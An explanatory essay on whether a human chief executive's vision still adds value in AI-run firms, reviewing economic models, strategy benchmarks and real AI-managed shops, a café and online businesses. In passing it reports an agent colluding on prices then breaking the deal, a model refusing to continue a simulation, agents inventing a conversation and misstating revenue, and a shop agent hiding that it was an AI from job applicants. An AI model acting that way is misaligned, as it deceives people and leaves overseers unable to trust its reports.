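The arguments so far assume that a leader's vision is valuable when it is right. Economists have also studied how it can be valuable because other people know about it and act on it. *Visionaries, Managers, and Strategic Direction* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 2000) describes a "visionary" chief executive as one with a known bias towards certain projects. Employees earn something from their ideas only if the firm carries them out, so they have more reason to work on a kind of project if they know the boss will favour it.

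Van den Steen (2001), in *Organizational Beliefs and Managerial Vision*, defined vision as a very strong belief about the right course for the firm, stronger than the board's own. In his model, an employee works to find a project of type A or type B, and only one type will succeed. The manager sees the project's cost and decides whether to approve it. A manager who is more convinced of A approves more A projects, which encourages employees who also believe in A and discourages those who strongly favour B. People who can choose their employer tend to work for managers who agree with them, so the firm with the strongest vision discourages fewer of its employees than one might expect.

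The table applies the model's formulas to an invented case. The board thinks A has a 60 percent chance of being right, and all the employees work on A. The employees get half the revenue from any success, and a project's cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to the full revenue. The number of ideas they find rises in proportion to the chance of approval. Ideas and profit are set to 100 for a manager who agrees with the board.

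| Manager's confidence in A | Projects approved | Ideas found | Profit | Profit if effort never changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 80% | 40% | 133 | 119 | 89 |
| 100% | 50% | 167 | 93 | 56 |

The overconfident manager approves some projects that cost too much, which lowers the profit per idea. The additional ideas more than make up for this at 80 percent confidence, but not at 100 percent.

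The last column matters most for a firm staffed by AI. Van den Steen proved that if effort makes no difference to how many projects employees find, the best manager has the same belief as the board. He was writing about people, so applying the result to AI is an inference, though it seems a fairly safe one. AI agents presumably search just as hard whether the chief executive approves 30 percent of their proposals or 50 percent. They also don't choose their employer. A human-led AI firm would then suffer all the losses from its leader's overconfidence without getting any extra effort from its staff.

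Vision could keep some of its value with AI agents because it helps coordinate work. In the 2005 published version of his paper, Van den Steen says that shared beliefs give a firm direction as well as affecting incentives. AI agents also need a common direction, or some might design parts for a product that others have abandoned. But a firm can write that direction into their instructions, which doesn't require the leader to be biased or human.

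Vision would still matter to people the firm depends on but can't instruct. A supplier may have to spend $200 million on a plant that makes parts for only one customer. It will want to know that the customer won't change its mind next year, and a chief executive with a reputation for stubbornness offers some assurance. It is unclear whether an AI could offer the same. Its owners could publish its instructions, which they can't do with a person's mind, but they could also replace it overnight. A leader's conviction would also motivate staff in firms that keep many human employees, so it should be worth more in a restaurant chain than in Branwen's pyramid.

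Van den Steen's model also gives a reason to be careful with the example of Steve Jobs. Suppose 1,000 firms each bet everything on one of two technologies with equal chances, while another 1,000 divide their money between the two. The 500 most successful firms and the 500 least successful will all have made bold bets. People remember the winners and conclude that vision leads to success. Van den Steen names Jobs, Sam Walton and Bill Gates among the founders who may have been more confident than the odds justified and turned out to be right.

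Van den Steen (2016), in *Strategy and the Strategist*, found that a leader's strong belief may improve how well a firm carries out its strategy, but only if the belief is about a strategic decision the leader controls. If a human chief executive announced a bold direction and then signed whatever the AI recommended, a supplier would have no reason to build a plant that depends on that direction.

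## How do AI systems compare with people in tests of strategic judgement?

Whether a firm gains from having a person set its direction depends partly on whether people still do this better than AI. Since 2025, researchers have had AI models forecast which products will attract money, choose experiments and run simulated companies, in some cases alongside people. The best models have beaten the people tested at choosing among options that somebody else had set out. They have been much less consistent at running a simulated business, and some of them show the myopia that Branwen expected. None of the tests measures whether AI can come up with a good new direction for a firm.

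### Picking projects that will raise money

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar and colleagues compared people and AI at strategic foresight, meaning how accurately they predict uncertain business outcomes. At the end of October 2025, they selected 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site. Nobody yet knew how much each project would raise, so the answers could not have been in any model's training data. All participants read the same summaries of about 500 words, which left out each product's name and the money raised so far.

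About 20 models judged every pair of 30 projects twice, once in each order, and the researchers turned each model's 870 verdicts into a ranking. In addition, 346 managers judged three pairs each, and the researchers combined their verdicts into a single ranking. Three investors with business-school training ranked all 30 projects on camera, without AI or the internet.

The main measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order matches the real one and about 0 for a random order:

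*rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared errors in rank) / (n³ − n)*

In the table, *n* is the number of projects. The typical error, calculated from each correlation, is the root-mean-square distance between a project's predicted and actual rank. The last column shows the money raised by an evaluator's top five picks as a share of the money raised by the actual top five.

| Who ranked the projects | Rank correlation | Typical error | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
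|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 6 places | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 9 places | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 11 places | 56% | 85% |
| Random order | 0 | 12 places | 50% | 19% |

Gemini was the most accurate model, and most of OpenAI's GPT-5 models came close, at 0.67 to 0.71. The weakest investor scored 0.04, barely better than guessing. Gemini's lead over the managers is statistically significant, but its lead over the best investor falls just short of significance. Three investors are too few to represent a profession, and these three were students or recent graduates, though they had worked in fields such as venture capital and consulting.

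The managers ranked the projects badly but still captured 85 percent of the money raised by the top five, about as much as the better models. Most of their mistakes seem to have been among mediocre projects, where they made little difference to the total. The most successful project raised $481,926, roughly 40 percent of the top-five total, so a list without it could capture at most about 60 percent. With so few projects, this measure depends heavily on whether a list includes that one.

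Eleven models captured more than 83 percent, so they must all have picked that project. This is some evidence against Felin's worry that AI will overlook unusual successes, although a half-million-dollar campaign is a modest outlier.

Combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than Gemini's ranking alone. Averaging tends to pull a good ranking towards a worse one unless the two make different mistakes. But Csaszar and colleagues only combined finished rankings, and didn't test a person who could question the AI or who knew something the summaries left out.

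A Kickstarter campaign ends within weeks, and its outcome reflects what buyers want when they see the product. A chief executive more often needs to know whether a product will still sell in five years and whether the firm can build it. The finding applies best to screening, such as an investor deciding which of 200 proposals to read carefully.

### Choosing which experiments to run

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) defined research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. They tested only design and interpretation, using eight problems from AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model.

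The model under test described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same one every time, carried it out. This kept skill at programming from affecting the score. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each problem with the same coding agent and no AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt on each problem became the standard for comparison:

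*compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed for the same result*

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, meaning it would take about 17 hours of computing to match an expert result that took 40. The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight problems and the model did far better on some than on others. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert.

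Since December 2025, the leading models' multiplier, which reflects how efficiently they get as far as an expert, has doubled about every three months. But the quality of their final results when they use the whole budget has kept doubling only about every 15 months.

TasteVal does not quite test the taste that Branwen meant, because a researcher in it gets a score for each solution and can see what counts as better. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the problems, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06.

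With only four problems, those falls could be due to chance. The experts also worked with the score visible, so nobody knows how much worse they would have done without it. Still, the falls are the best available hint of how much AI's judgement depends on having a target, and they suggest that it depends heavily on one.

The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

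### Running a software company for 500 days

A chief executive has to deal with the consequences of each choice, which a test of separate predictions doesn't measure. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had AI models run a simulated company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and it goes bankrupt if its cash falls below zero. The score is the cash it holds after 500 days.

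The model sets prices, buys advertising, funds research, pays for customer support and negotiates with large clients. It can't see how satisfied customers are or what they would pay, so it must infer both from cancellations, sales records and complaints on a simulated social network. The costs of its decisions are immediate, while the benefits of research or a better reputation may take weeks to appear. Meanwhile, competitors keep raising the quality that customers expect.

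Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. In the study's July revision, only three models finished any run with more than the starting $1 million. None of them beat a fixed rule that kept prices constant, concentrated spending on a few customer groups and adjusted computing capacity to recent use.

The June version had looked much better for AI. Three models beat the rule in that version, according to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*.

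| | Best run, June | Best run, July | Bankrupt runs, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $47.2 million | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.8 million | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $21.3 million | $0.03 million | 2 of 3 |
| Fixed rule | $15.8 million | $15.8 million | – |

The rule earned the same amount both times, so the difference probably comes from how the models ran rather than from a change in the simulated market. The June results for Fable 5 were already hard to interpret because, according to The Decoder, the model refused to continue in one run and Opus 4.8 handled some of its requests in the other two.

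The software around a model also affects how well it does. When Chen and colleagues ran Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol inside popular coding assistants instead of their own simple set-up, both models acted less often and did worse. Because a result can fall from $27.8 million to $2.4 million between versions, it is a weak basis for ranking models and an even weaker one for predicting how AI would run a real firm.

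The rule also had an advantage, because Chen and colleagues tried various settings for it in the simulation and reported the best, while each model had to run an unfamiliar company. The rule's result therefore shows how much a steady, well-tuned policy could make, not what an unimaginative manager would have earned on a first attempt. Chen and colleagues roughly estimate that the most anyone could make is far higher, at $2.2 billion.

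CEO-Bench also had no human comparison group. A typical first-time founder with $1 million might go bankrupt as often as the models did. The results can therefore show that AI manages this company badly compared with what is possible, but not that a person would manage it better.

The length of the simulation doesn't explain the failures by itself either. Chen and colleagues shortened it to 50 days and told the models to maximize cash by then, and every model they tested finished with less than it started with. In the June version, GPT-5.5 had been the only model to make a profit over 50 days. A model that spent very little could presumably have kept most of its $1 million. These models instead spent money on growth that could not pay off in time, which is almost the opposite of short-sightedness.

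The stronger models were better at finding things out. In their best runs, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 put more of their advertising money into the channel that worked best for each customer group, and their early forecasts of how much cash they would have in four weeks were much more accurate than those of weaker models. Fable 5 was still changing its plans near the end, but the older Opus 4.7 looked short-sighted, repeatedly choosing to spend less, wait and protect its cash. Opus 4.7's best run ended with about $71,000.

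CEO-Bench's scoring also rewards short-term thinking. Only cash on day 500 counts, so customers who would keep paying after that add nothing to the score. In their best runs, Opus 4.8 had lost all its customers by the middle of the simulation, and GPT-5.6 Sol had lost all of its customers by day 420. Both still ranked in the top three, although few buyers would want a company with no customers.

### Running vending machines

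Running a vending machine is a simpler test of whether AI can keep a business going. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation by Andon Labs in which a model runs one machine for a year, dealing with suppliers, stock, prices and daily fees. In a competitive version covered in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines on a busy San Francisco street. Opus 5 had the highest average balance, at $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it.

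The original Vending-Bench tested only one person, and later models have beaten that person's result. Chen and colleagues also point out that another language model plays the suppliers, so an agent may win better terms with promises that no real supplier would believe.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVend*, avoided that problem by using fixed rules and estimating demand from a real vending company's sales records. One model manages 20 machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. The machines are in places such as factories and campuses, where customers want different things. Stock takes about three days to reach the warehouse, and each refill visit costs 35 yuan.

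The baseline is again a rule, but a more sophisticated one than in CEO-Bench. It sets stock levels based on the last 30 days' sales and tries small price changes to see whether profit rises.

| | Average final assets, in yuan |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,000 |
| Rule | 211,000 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,000 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 92,000 |

GPT-6.1 Sol beat the rule in all three of its runs, and the other four models never did. Every run made money. All five models are newer than those in CEO-Bench, so CEO-Bench alone is not enough to conclude that simple rules still beat every AI at running a business.

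Many of the mistakes that Shi and colleagues describe have little to do with strategy. Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product that had not sold for weeks, when 2,158 were already in the warehouse. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid for a visit to add four items to a machine. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send out more units than it had, corrected the error, and made it again five days later.

A stock clerk or an ordinary inventory program would prevent errors like these, but a visionary at the top of the firm would not. If such errors are the main weakness of AI-run businesses, firms have reason to keep someone to check the work rather than someone to set the direction.

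### Do the models favour the short term?

*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of myopia. It tested 34 models on Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use to teach managers how to balance an old business against a new one.

The player runs a battery company for eight years. About 80 percent of its revenue comes from an established type of battery and 20 percent from supercapacitors, a newer technology. Around the fourth year, foreign competition pushes down prices in the established business. Supercapacitors can then grow very fast, but only if the player has paid for several years of research before it produced much. The budget can't cover everything. The company fires a manager who misses sales forecasts badly or loses money three years in a row, so moving into supercapacitors too early can end the game.

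Allen and McDonald changed the names of the company and its products so that a model could not simply recall published advice on how to win. They compared the models with the first attempts of 249 MBA students at an American university. Neither group had instructions to maximize any particular result. The score was an average of total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from supercapacitors, each rescaled as follows:

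*rescaled result = (result − lowest result) / (highest result − lowest result)*

Several models from late 2024 and early 2025 beat the student average. OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini did best, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. These models kept the old business profitable while funding the new one. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell below the student average, as did Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 later.

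The weaker group earned fairly high profits but had little revenue from supercapacitors, because it put its research money into the old business. GPT-5's explanation for one decision to stop supercapacitor research was "long lead times and poor fit with current market requirements". Both reasons were true at the time, so the decision is a good example of the "justifiable" choice that Branwen had in mind.

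Allen and McDonald also checked whether the models scored badly because the company fired them early or because they thought profit was the goal. The models made the same choices in a version without firing. When the instructions emphasized the new technology, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly and still did worse than the smaller models had done without that hint. o3-mini did much worse with the hint, because it neglected the old business and was fired.

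A model's release date doesn't fully explain how myopic it is. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on the same day in April 2025, but they fell on opposite sides of the student average. Allen and McDonald suggest that developers who tune models for coding, science and conversation may be making them worse at handling uncertainty. Their suggestion would fit the argument that training favours whatever developers can check, but the study doesn't test it.

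The result also depends on growth's weight in the score. The table shows two invented runs, with each result rescaled to between 0 and 1.

| | Old business only | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Revenue | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Supercapacitor revenue | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Score with equal weights | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Score with 80% weight on profit | 0.76 | 0.69 |

With equal weights the balanced run wins, but an owner who cared mostly about profit would prefer the other one. Profit here is the total over eight years, so a model that ignored supercapacitors may have been neglecting what would happen to the company after the game ended, rather than seeking quick profit. Nobody had asked it to consider that, though a good chief executive probably would anyway.

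The students are an imperfect comparison group. Their course covered new technologies that overturn established businesses, so they had good reason to expect such a technology in the game. They played at home for an hour or two, with no grade at stake. Some of those who played from 2023 on may have used ChatGPT despite instructions not to, but 169 of the 249 had played by 2020, before it existed.

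The gap between people and AI is far larger in the business game *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)* (Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025). Players build rides and shops, hire staff and try to make a park as valuable as possible. The easy version lasts 50 days. The medium version lasts 100 and requires players to pay for research before they can get better rides and staff. The best model, GPT-5, reached 8.8 percent of the human score in the easy version and 4.4 percent in the medium one. People built more valuable parks in the longer version, while the models built less valuable ones.

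Those percentages exaggerate the difference in ability. The human scores come from an online leaderboard, where players could retry the same park as often as they liked and share strategies. The models got the manual and one attempt at a time, and could see only their last five moves. A practice period of 100 game days raised GPT-5's score in the medium version to 6.5 percent, but most other models did not improve.

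The models' choices are more informative than the scores. In 14 runs, models other than GPT-5 paid for research into an expensive roller coaster, but in 13 of those runs they never built it. Almost none paid for research into better staff, which a large park needs. Claude and Gemini did nothing on more than 40 percent of their turns.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues call this approach myopic, but a preference for quick rewards is only one possible cause. When they let the small model GPT-5 Nano try out moves in the real simulator and look four days ahead, its score in the medium version rose from 0.4 to 1.6 percent. This means its poor choices came at least partly from failing to predict their consequences. Better forecasting would help with that problem, but a model that predicts the consequences correctly and still chooses the quick profit would need different training.

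Some leading models of 2025 were therefore short-sighted, and their simulated firms did much worse as a result. But smaller models from the same developers avoided the mistake, so language models are not inherently short-sighted. Allen and McDonald ran their last tests in December 2025, and newer models may do better or worse.

### Conceiving a new direction

In all these tests, someone has already decided what the choices are. The Kickstarter projects existed before anyone ranked them. In Back Bay Battery, the player can choose to research supercapacitors from the first day, and only has to decide how much to spend on them and when. A real battery company might never have heard of supercapacitors, or might have 50 such technologies to consider.

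TasteVal includes the closest thing to a test of originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI sort 540 of the models' final solutions by how new they were. Most adjusted a known method or combined several, some changed a known part, and none contained a part that was new to the research literature. Jaffe and Sherburn also looked through about 1,600 experiments from the best runs, including failed ones, and found nothing new either.

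The human experts produced nothing new by that standard. Of their solutions, 20 percent adjusted a known method, 72 percent combined known methods and 8 percent changed part of a known method. A person with 40 hours of computing and a fixed problem has little reason to invent anything, so the result is almost no evidence of whether people or AI are more original when they are free to be.

The people in these tests were students, managers, researchers, game players and three young investors. None of the studies compared AI with experienced chief executives or with Branwen's rare "Steve Jobs-type". The Kickstarter result is a serious problem for the claim that people in general have better business taste than AI. It is weaker evidence about the best person a board could find, if it could recognize that person in advance.

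Testing strategic vision would require letting the player change what the company makes. The Decoder reports that CEO-Bench reduces the product to a single quality score because its designers found no reliable way to judge a switch to a different kind of product. The player can therefore improve the software but can't decide to sell something else. A board that wanted to delegate that decision to AI would also struggle to judge how well the AI made it.

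## What happened when AI was put in charge of real businesses?

A real business has problems that the simulations leave out, such as customers who lie and employees who turn up late. Since 2025, Anthropic and two start-ups have let AI run small shops, a café and some online products. The AI handled most of a manager's daily tasks, but it forgot its own rules and was easy to fool. None of the physical businesses made money at first. The AI hired people to do the physical work at a shop and the café. In the online businesses, the AI also did the work itself, while a person kept control of the direction.

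### A shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, set up a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office with a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran it for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claudius chose the products, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers' messages. Andon Labs' employees restocked the shop for an hourly fee and, without Claudius knowing, also acted as the wholesaler.

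The shop lost money, largely because Claudius was too accommodating. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted one too. Claudius bought many metal cubes and priced them below cost, which caused its steepest loss. It also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

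Claudius gave Anthropic's employees a 25 percent discount, although they made up nearly all of its customers. At that discount, a shop has to price everything at least a third above cost to break even. When someone pointed out the problem, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

At the end of March, it invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic does not know what caused this.

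Anthropic said it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business, but still thought that "AI middle-managers are plausibly on the horizon" because better tools and instructions could fix many of Claudius's mistakes.

### An AI boss for the AI shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December report on the second phase, describes a much better business. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records on customers and compare suppliers' prices in a web browser. The business expanded to New York and London. People still delivered the goods and stacked the shelves, and Claudius had to check with a person before each purchase because Anthropic gave it no way to pay.

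Loss-making weeks mostly disappeared during the second phase, but Anthropic wrote that the business still could not reliably make a profit even on its most popular items.

Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, and the number of items given away fell by half. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. In one message, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 but understated the remaining gap by about $64. Some nights the two agents exchanged long messages about "eternal transcendence".

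Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite its chief executive, Cash. Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, so they had many of the same blind spots. Ide and Talamàs assumed the same of AI managers and AI workers.

A third agent, which designed and sold custom merchandise, was more useful, probably because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's. One of the most effective changes was a simple procedure requiring Claudius to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them. Its quotes then had higher prices and longer waits, but they were more realistic. Anthropic wrote that it had "rediscovered that bureaucracy matters". Nobody tried a human chief executive, so the experiment can't show whether a person would have done better than Cash.

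The agents remained naive. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both Cash and Claudius were ready to go ahead until someone told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. In a vote on a name for the chief executive, another employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had backed one option. Claudius believed this and mistakenly announced that a member of staff was now the actual chief executive. The people running the experiment had to reverse it.

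By then Anthropic's employees were growing tired of tricking Claudius, so Anthropic handed it to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who found new ways to get things for free.

### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs opened a shop to the public on April 1, 2026, according to the news site Pirate Wires. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that the lab signed a three-year lease and gave a corporate card and $100,000 to Luna, an AI agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The lab told Luna to open a store and make a profit. Luna designed the brand and chose the stock, prices and opening hours. One of the lab's founders said Luna had full autonomy apart from signing the lease, but Moneywise reports that staff still approve significant purchases.

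This is one of the few cases in which AI had some say in what the business would be. Luna chose books, candles, prints and games. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) compared the store to any other boutique with "mediocre home decor". This is only slight evidence that AI lacks vision, because most people given the same instructions would probably have opened something conventional too.

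Luna advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them a job after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. It did not always mention that it was an AI, reasoning that doing so would "likely deter good applicants". The people it hired greet customers and restock the shelves.

A new shop assistant would have caught many of Luna's mistakes. It ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. It tried to hire a painter based in Afghanistan. The day after opening, it lost the staff rota and had to email every employee to ask whether anyone could come in.

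In June, two visitors from a hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline. The employee in the shop couldn't accept any form of payment because nobody had authorized them to. The visitors then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, and the mugs arrived broken. The employee could have completed the sale in a minute if Luna had delegated that decision, so in this case the shop would have done better with no manager.

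In August, the lab reported that Luna had dismissed an employee, the first case it knew of in which an AI boss had fired a person. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then forgotten it. The lab told Luna to look up its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed and carried out the recommendation. It is an exaggeration to say that an AI fired the employee, because people raised the question and made the final decision. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

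Soon after the shop opened, Luna predicted it would make a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By August the shop still had not made a profit.

### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, managed by Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes how Mona read the lease, listed the permits and approvals it needed, and hired two baristas, whom it manages through a messaging app.

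The café took in over $4,000 in its first 14 days. One customer paid $952 for 300 vouchers for free coffee, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the total includes both payments, they account for roughly 30 percent of it. The café also still had to make up to 300 coffees to honor the vouchers.

By June, a screen on the café's wall showed 18,486 kronor (about $1,700) left of the original 300,000 (about $28,000), according to Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). The balance had fallen 93.8 percent in under three months. An earlier report, TBS Graduates' *AI manages Swedish café while humans still brew the coffee*, gave a smaller starting budget of just over $21,000.

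The fall in cash makes Mona's management look worse than it was, because it is measured from March 15, a month before the café opened, and much of the money went on setting up. But the balance was still falling in June, so set-up costs were not the only problem.

*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes a post in which Andon Labs says that its AI, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but the staff explained that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed its stranger purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

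One of Mona's baristas, quoted in Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, said the pay was good, but that Mona sent messages at all hours of the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for purchases himself. Andon Labs said it would have stepped in if Mona had set the pay too low.

### Online businesses run by Steve-001

The *Mini Amusement Parks* simulation came from Skyfall AI, a start-up whose founders had sold an AI laboratory to Microsoft. In July 2026, Skyfall announced that it wanted to put its own AI in charge of a real company. Gil (2026) reported in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* that Skyfall would spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail business and aim to double the firm's revenue within six months.

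By November 9 it had bought three small online businesses and put them under Steve-001, a network of AI agents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, and Skyfall AI's own announcement give these results:

| Business | Time under Steve-001 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | Over two months | Monthly revenue up 127.7% |
| Second | Over two months | Revenue about 3% below its level at purchase, but stable after a five-year decline |
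| Third | One week | Too early to judge |

The company calls Steve "the world's first AI CEO", but a human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. Before Steve acts, software checks the action against the owner's rules. The software then allows the action, allows it with a notice to the owner, asks the owner for approval, or blocks it. For example, an owner might allow refunds of up to $30 and require approval for larger ones. This oversight makes the businesses much closer to human-led AI firms than to fully automated ones.

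During a website update, an agent responsible for growth assigned the job to an engineering agent, which sent it back. They kept passing it to each other because neither took responsibility for it and one lacked the access it needed. Steve eventually changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent would settle such disputes. The AI workers needed a manager, and another AI could do that job because deciding who should update a website takes authority but very little vision.

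All of these figures come from Skyfall, and no comparison business shows what would have happened without Steve. The announcement gives growth rates but no dollar amounts, which matters for very small firms. A business earning $2,000 a month could grow 127.7 percent by signing one customer who pays $2,554. Skyfall also measured the growth "over the last quarter", although Steve had been in charge for just over two months, so some of the growth may have come before Steve took over.

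New owners also often pay attention to a product that the previous owner had neglected. Skyfall was looking for founders who were "ready to hand it off", so a person who took over might have raised revenue too. Revenue can also grow while profit falls, if advertising to new customers costs more than they pay. Skyfall now plans to spend $2 million on five more start-ups. It could learn much more by buying ten similar start-ups and giving half to human managers.

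### Why people worked under AI in the shop and the café

The arrangement depended on what kind of work the business involved.

| | Daily management | Other work | What people above the AI kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's shop | AI | AI dealt with customers; people moved the goods | The goal and approval of purchases |
| Andon Labs' shop and café | AI | Mostly people | The goal and the power to overrule |
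| Skyfall's businesses | AI | AI | The direction and the largest decisions |

Luna and Mona could compare suppliers or draw up a rota, but they couldn't carry a box or pour milk, so they could replace a manager long before they could replace a barista. According to TBS Graduates, one of the café's baristas said that workers like him were safe but middle bosses should worry. Skyfall's businesses have no shelves to fill, so AI could do the lowest-level work as well. Both arrangements fit the idea that automation begins with whatever work AI can do, at any level of the firm.

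The shop and the café are still weak evidence that ordinary firms will automate from the top down. Andon Labs put AI in charge because it wanted to study AI managers, and no human manager had to give up a job. The automation also stopped well below the top, since Andon Labs supplied the money, set the goal and, in San Francisco, formally employs the staff. In terms of Csaszar and colleagues' delegation ladder, Luna is a unit manager with unusually wide discretion, and the lab is the head office.

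### What small businesses can show about large firms

The profits and losses of these businesses are weak evidence of how AI would do in a large firm. The lab's employees spend time watching and correcting the agents, and the cost of that time probably doesn't appear in the shop's accounts. If one engineer spent five hours a week on Luna at $100 an hour, that would cost $26,000 a year, over a quarter of Luna's starting budget.

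Publicity also distorts the sales. The café attracted 50 to 80 curious customers a day, many of whom would never have visited an ordinary café. Thirteen days after the shop opened, its AI manager wrote in *On Running a Real Business* that "the novelty brings people in once". At Anthropic, attention had the opposite effect, because employees enjoyed talking Claudius into giving things away. None of the businesses had a human-run counterpart for comparison, and a person opening a first café might also have spent most of the budget within three months.

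Andon Labs has a stake in how people read the results. Its profile on the website of its investor, Y Combinator, says it is building "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". It has still published many embarrassing failures, which are more informative than the businesses' accounts.

Some of those failures would be far more serious in a large firm. The onion contract was worth about $260, but an AI that accepts a stranger's word about who is in charge could lose millions if it controlled a company's bank account. Forgetting a policy is also worse when the policy covers 10,000 employees instead of three.

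Large firms are better protected against an AI manager's mistakes, though. They usually have spending limits, a legal department and staff who check unusual orders, such as one for 1,000 toilet covers. Claudius improved when Anthropic gave it procedures and better records, which most large firms already have. An AI manager might therefore do better running one department of a retail chain than running a café alone.

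These experiments provide much less evidence about chief executives. Most of the decisions were about stock, prices and staff, and their results were visible within days or weeks. Branwen expected AI to make choices that look justifiable at the time and go wrong later, but buying 120 eggs for a café without a stove was clearly a mistake at the time. The people who stepped in mostly caught mistakes or reminded the AI of its own rules, which takes attention and common sense more than long-range vision.

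Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. If Andon Labs keeps paying, the shop's three-year lease would leave time to see whether an AI manager can win regular customers after the novelty wears off.

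## How much does a human at the top add to a firm's results?

Research on ordinary firms suggests that the choice of chief executive matters a good deal, though researchers disagree about how much of the apparent difference is luck. This research is a better guide to what a good chief executive is worth than the AI-run shop and café, where the people involved mostly caught mistakes. What a person would add to a capable AI is a separate question, and the evidence from experiments, chess and investment funds is mixed.

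### Splitting up the differences in profit

The CEO effect is the share of the differences in firms' results that is due to who the chief executive is. Researchers usually estimate it from return on assets, a firm's yearly profit as a percentage of its assets. They first remove the effects of the year, such as a recession, then those of the industry, and then the firm's own usual level of profit. If profits shift when a new chief executive arrives and stay different until that person leaves, researchers attribute the change to the chief executive.

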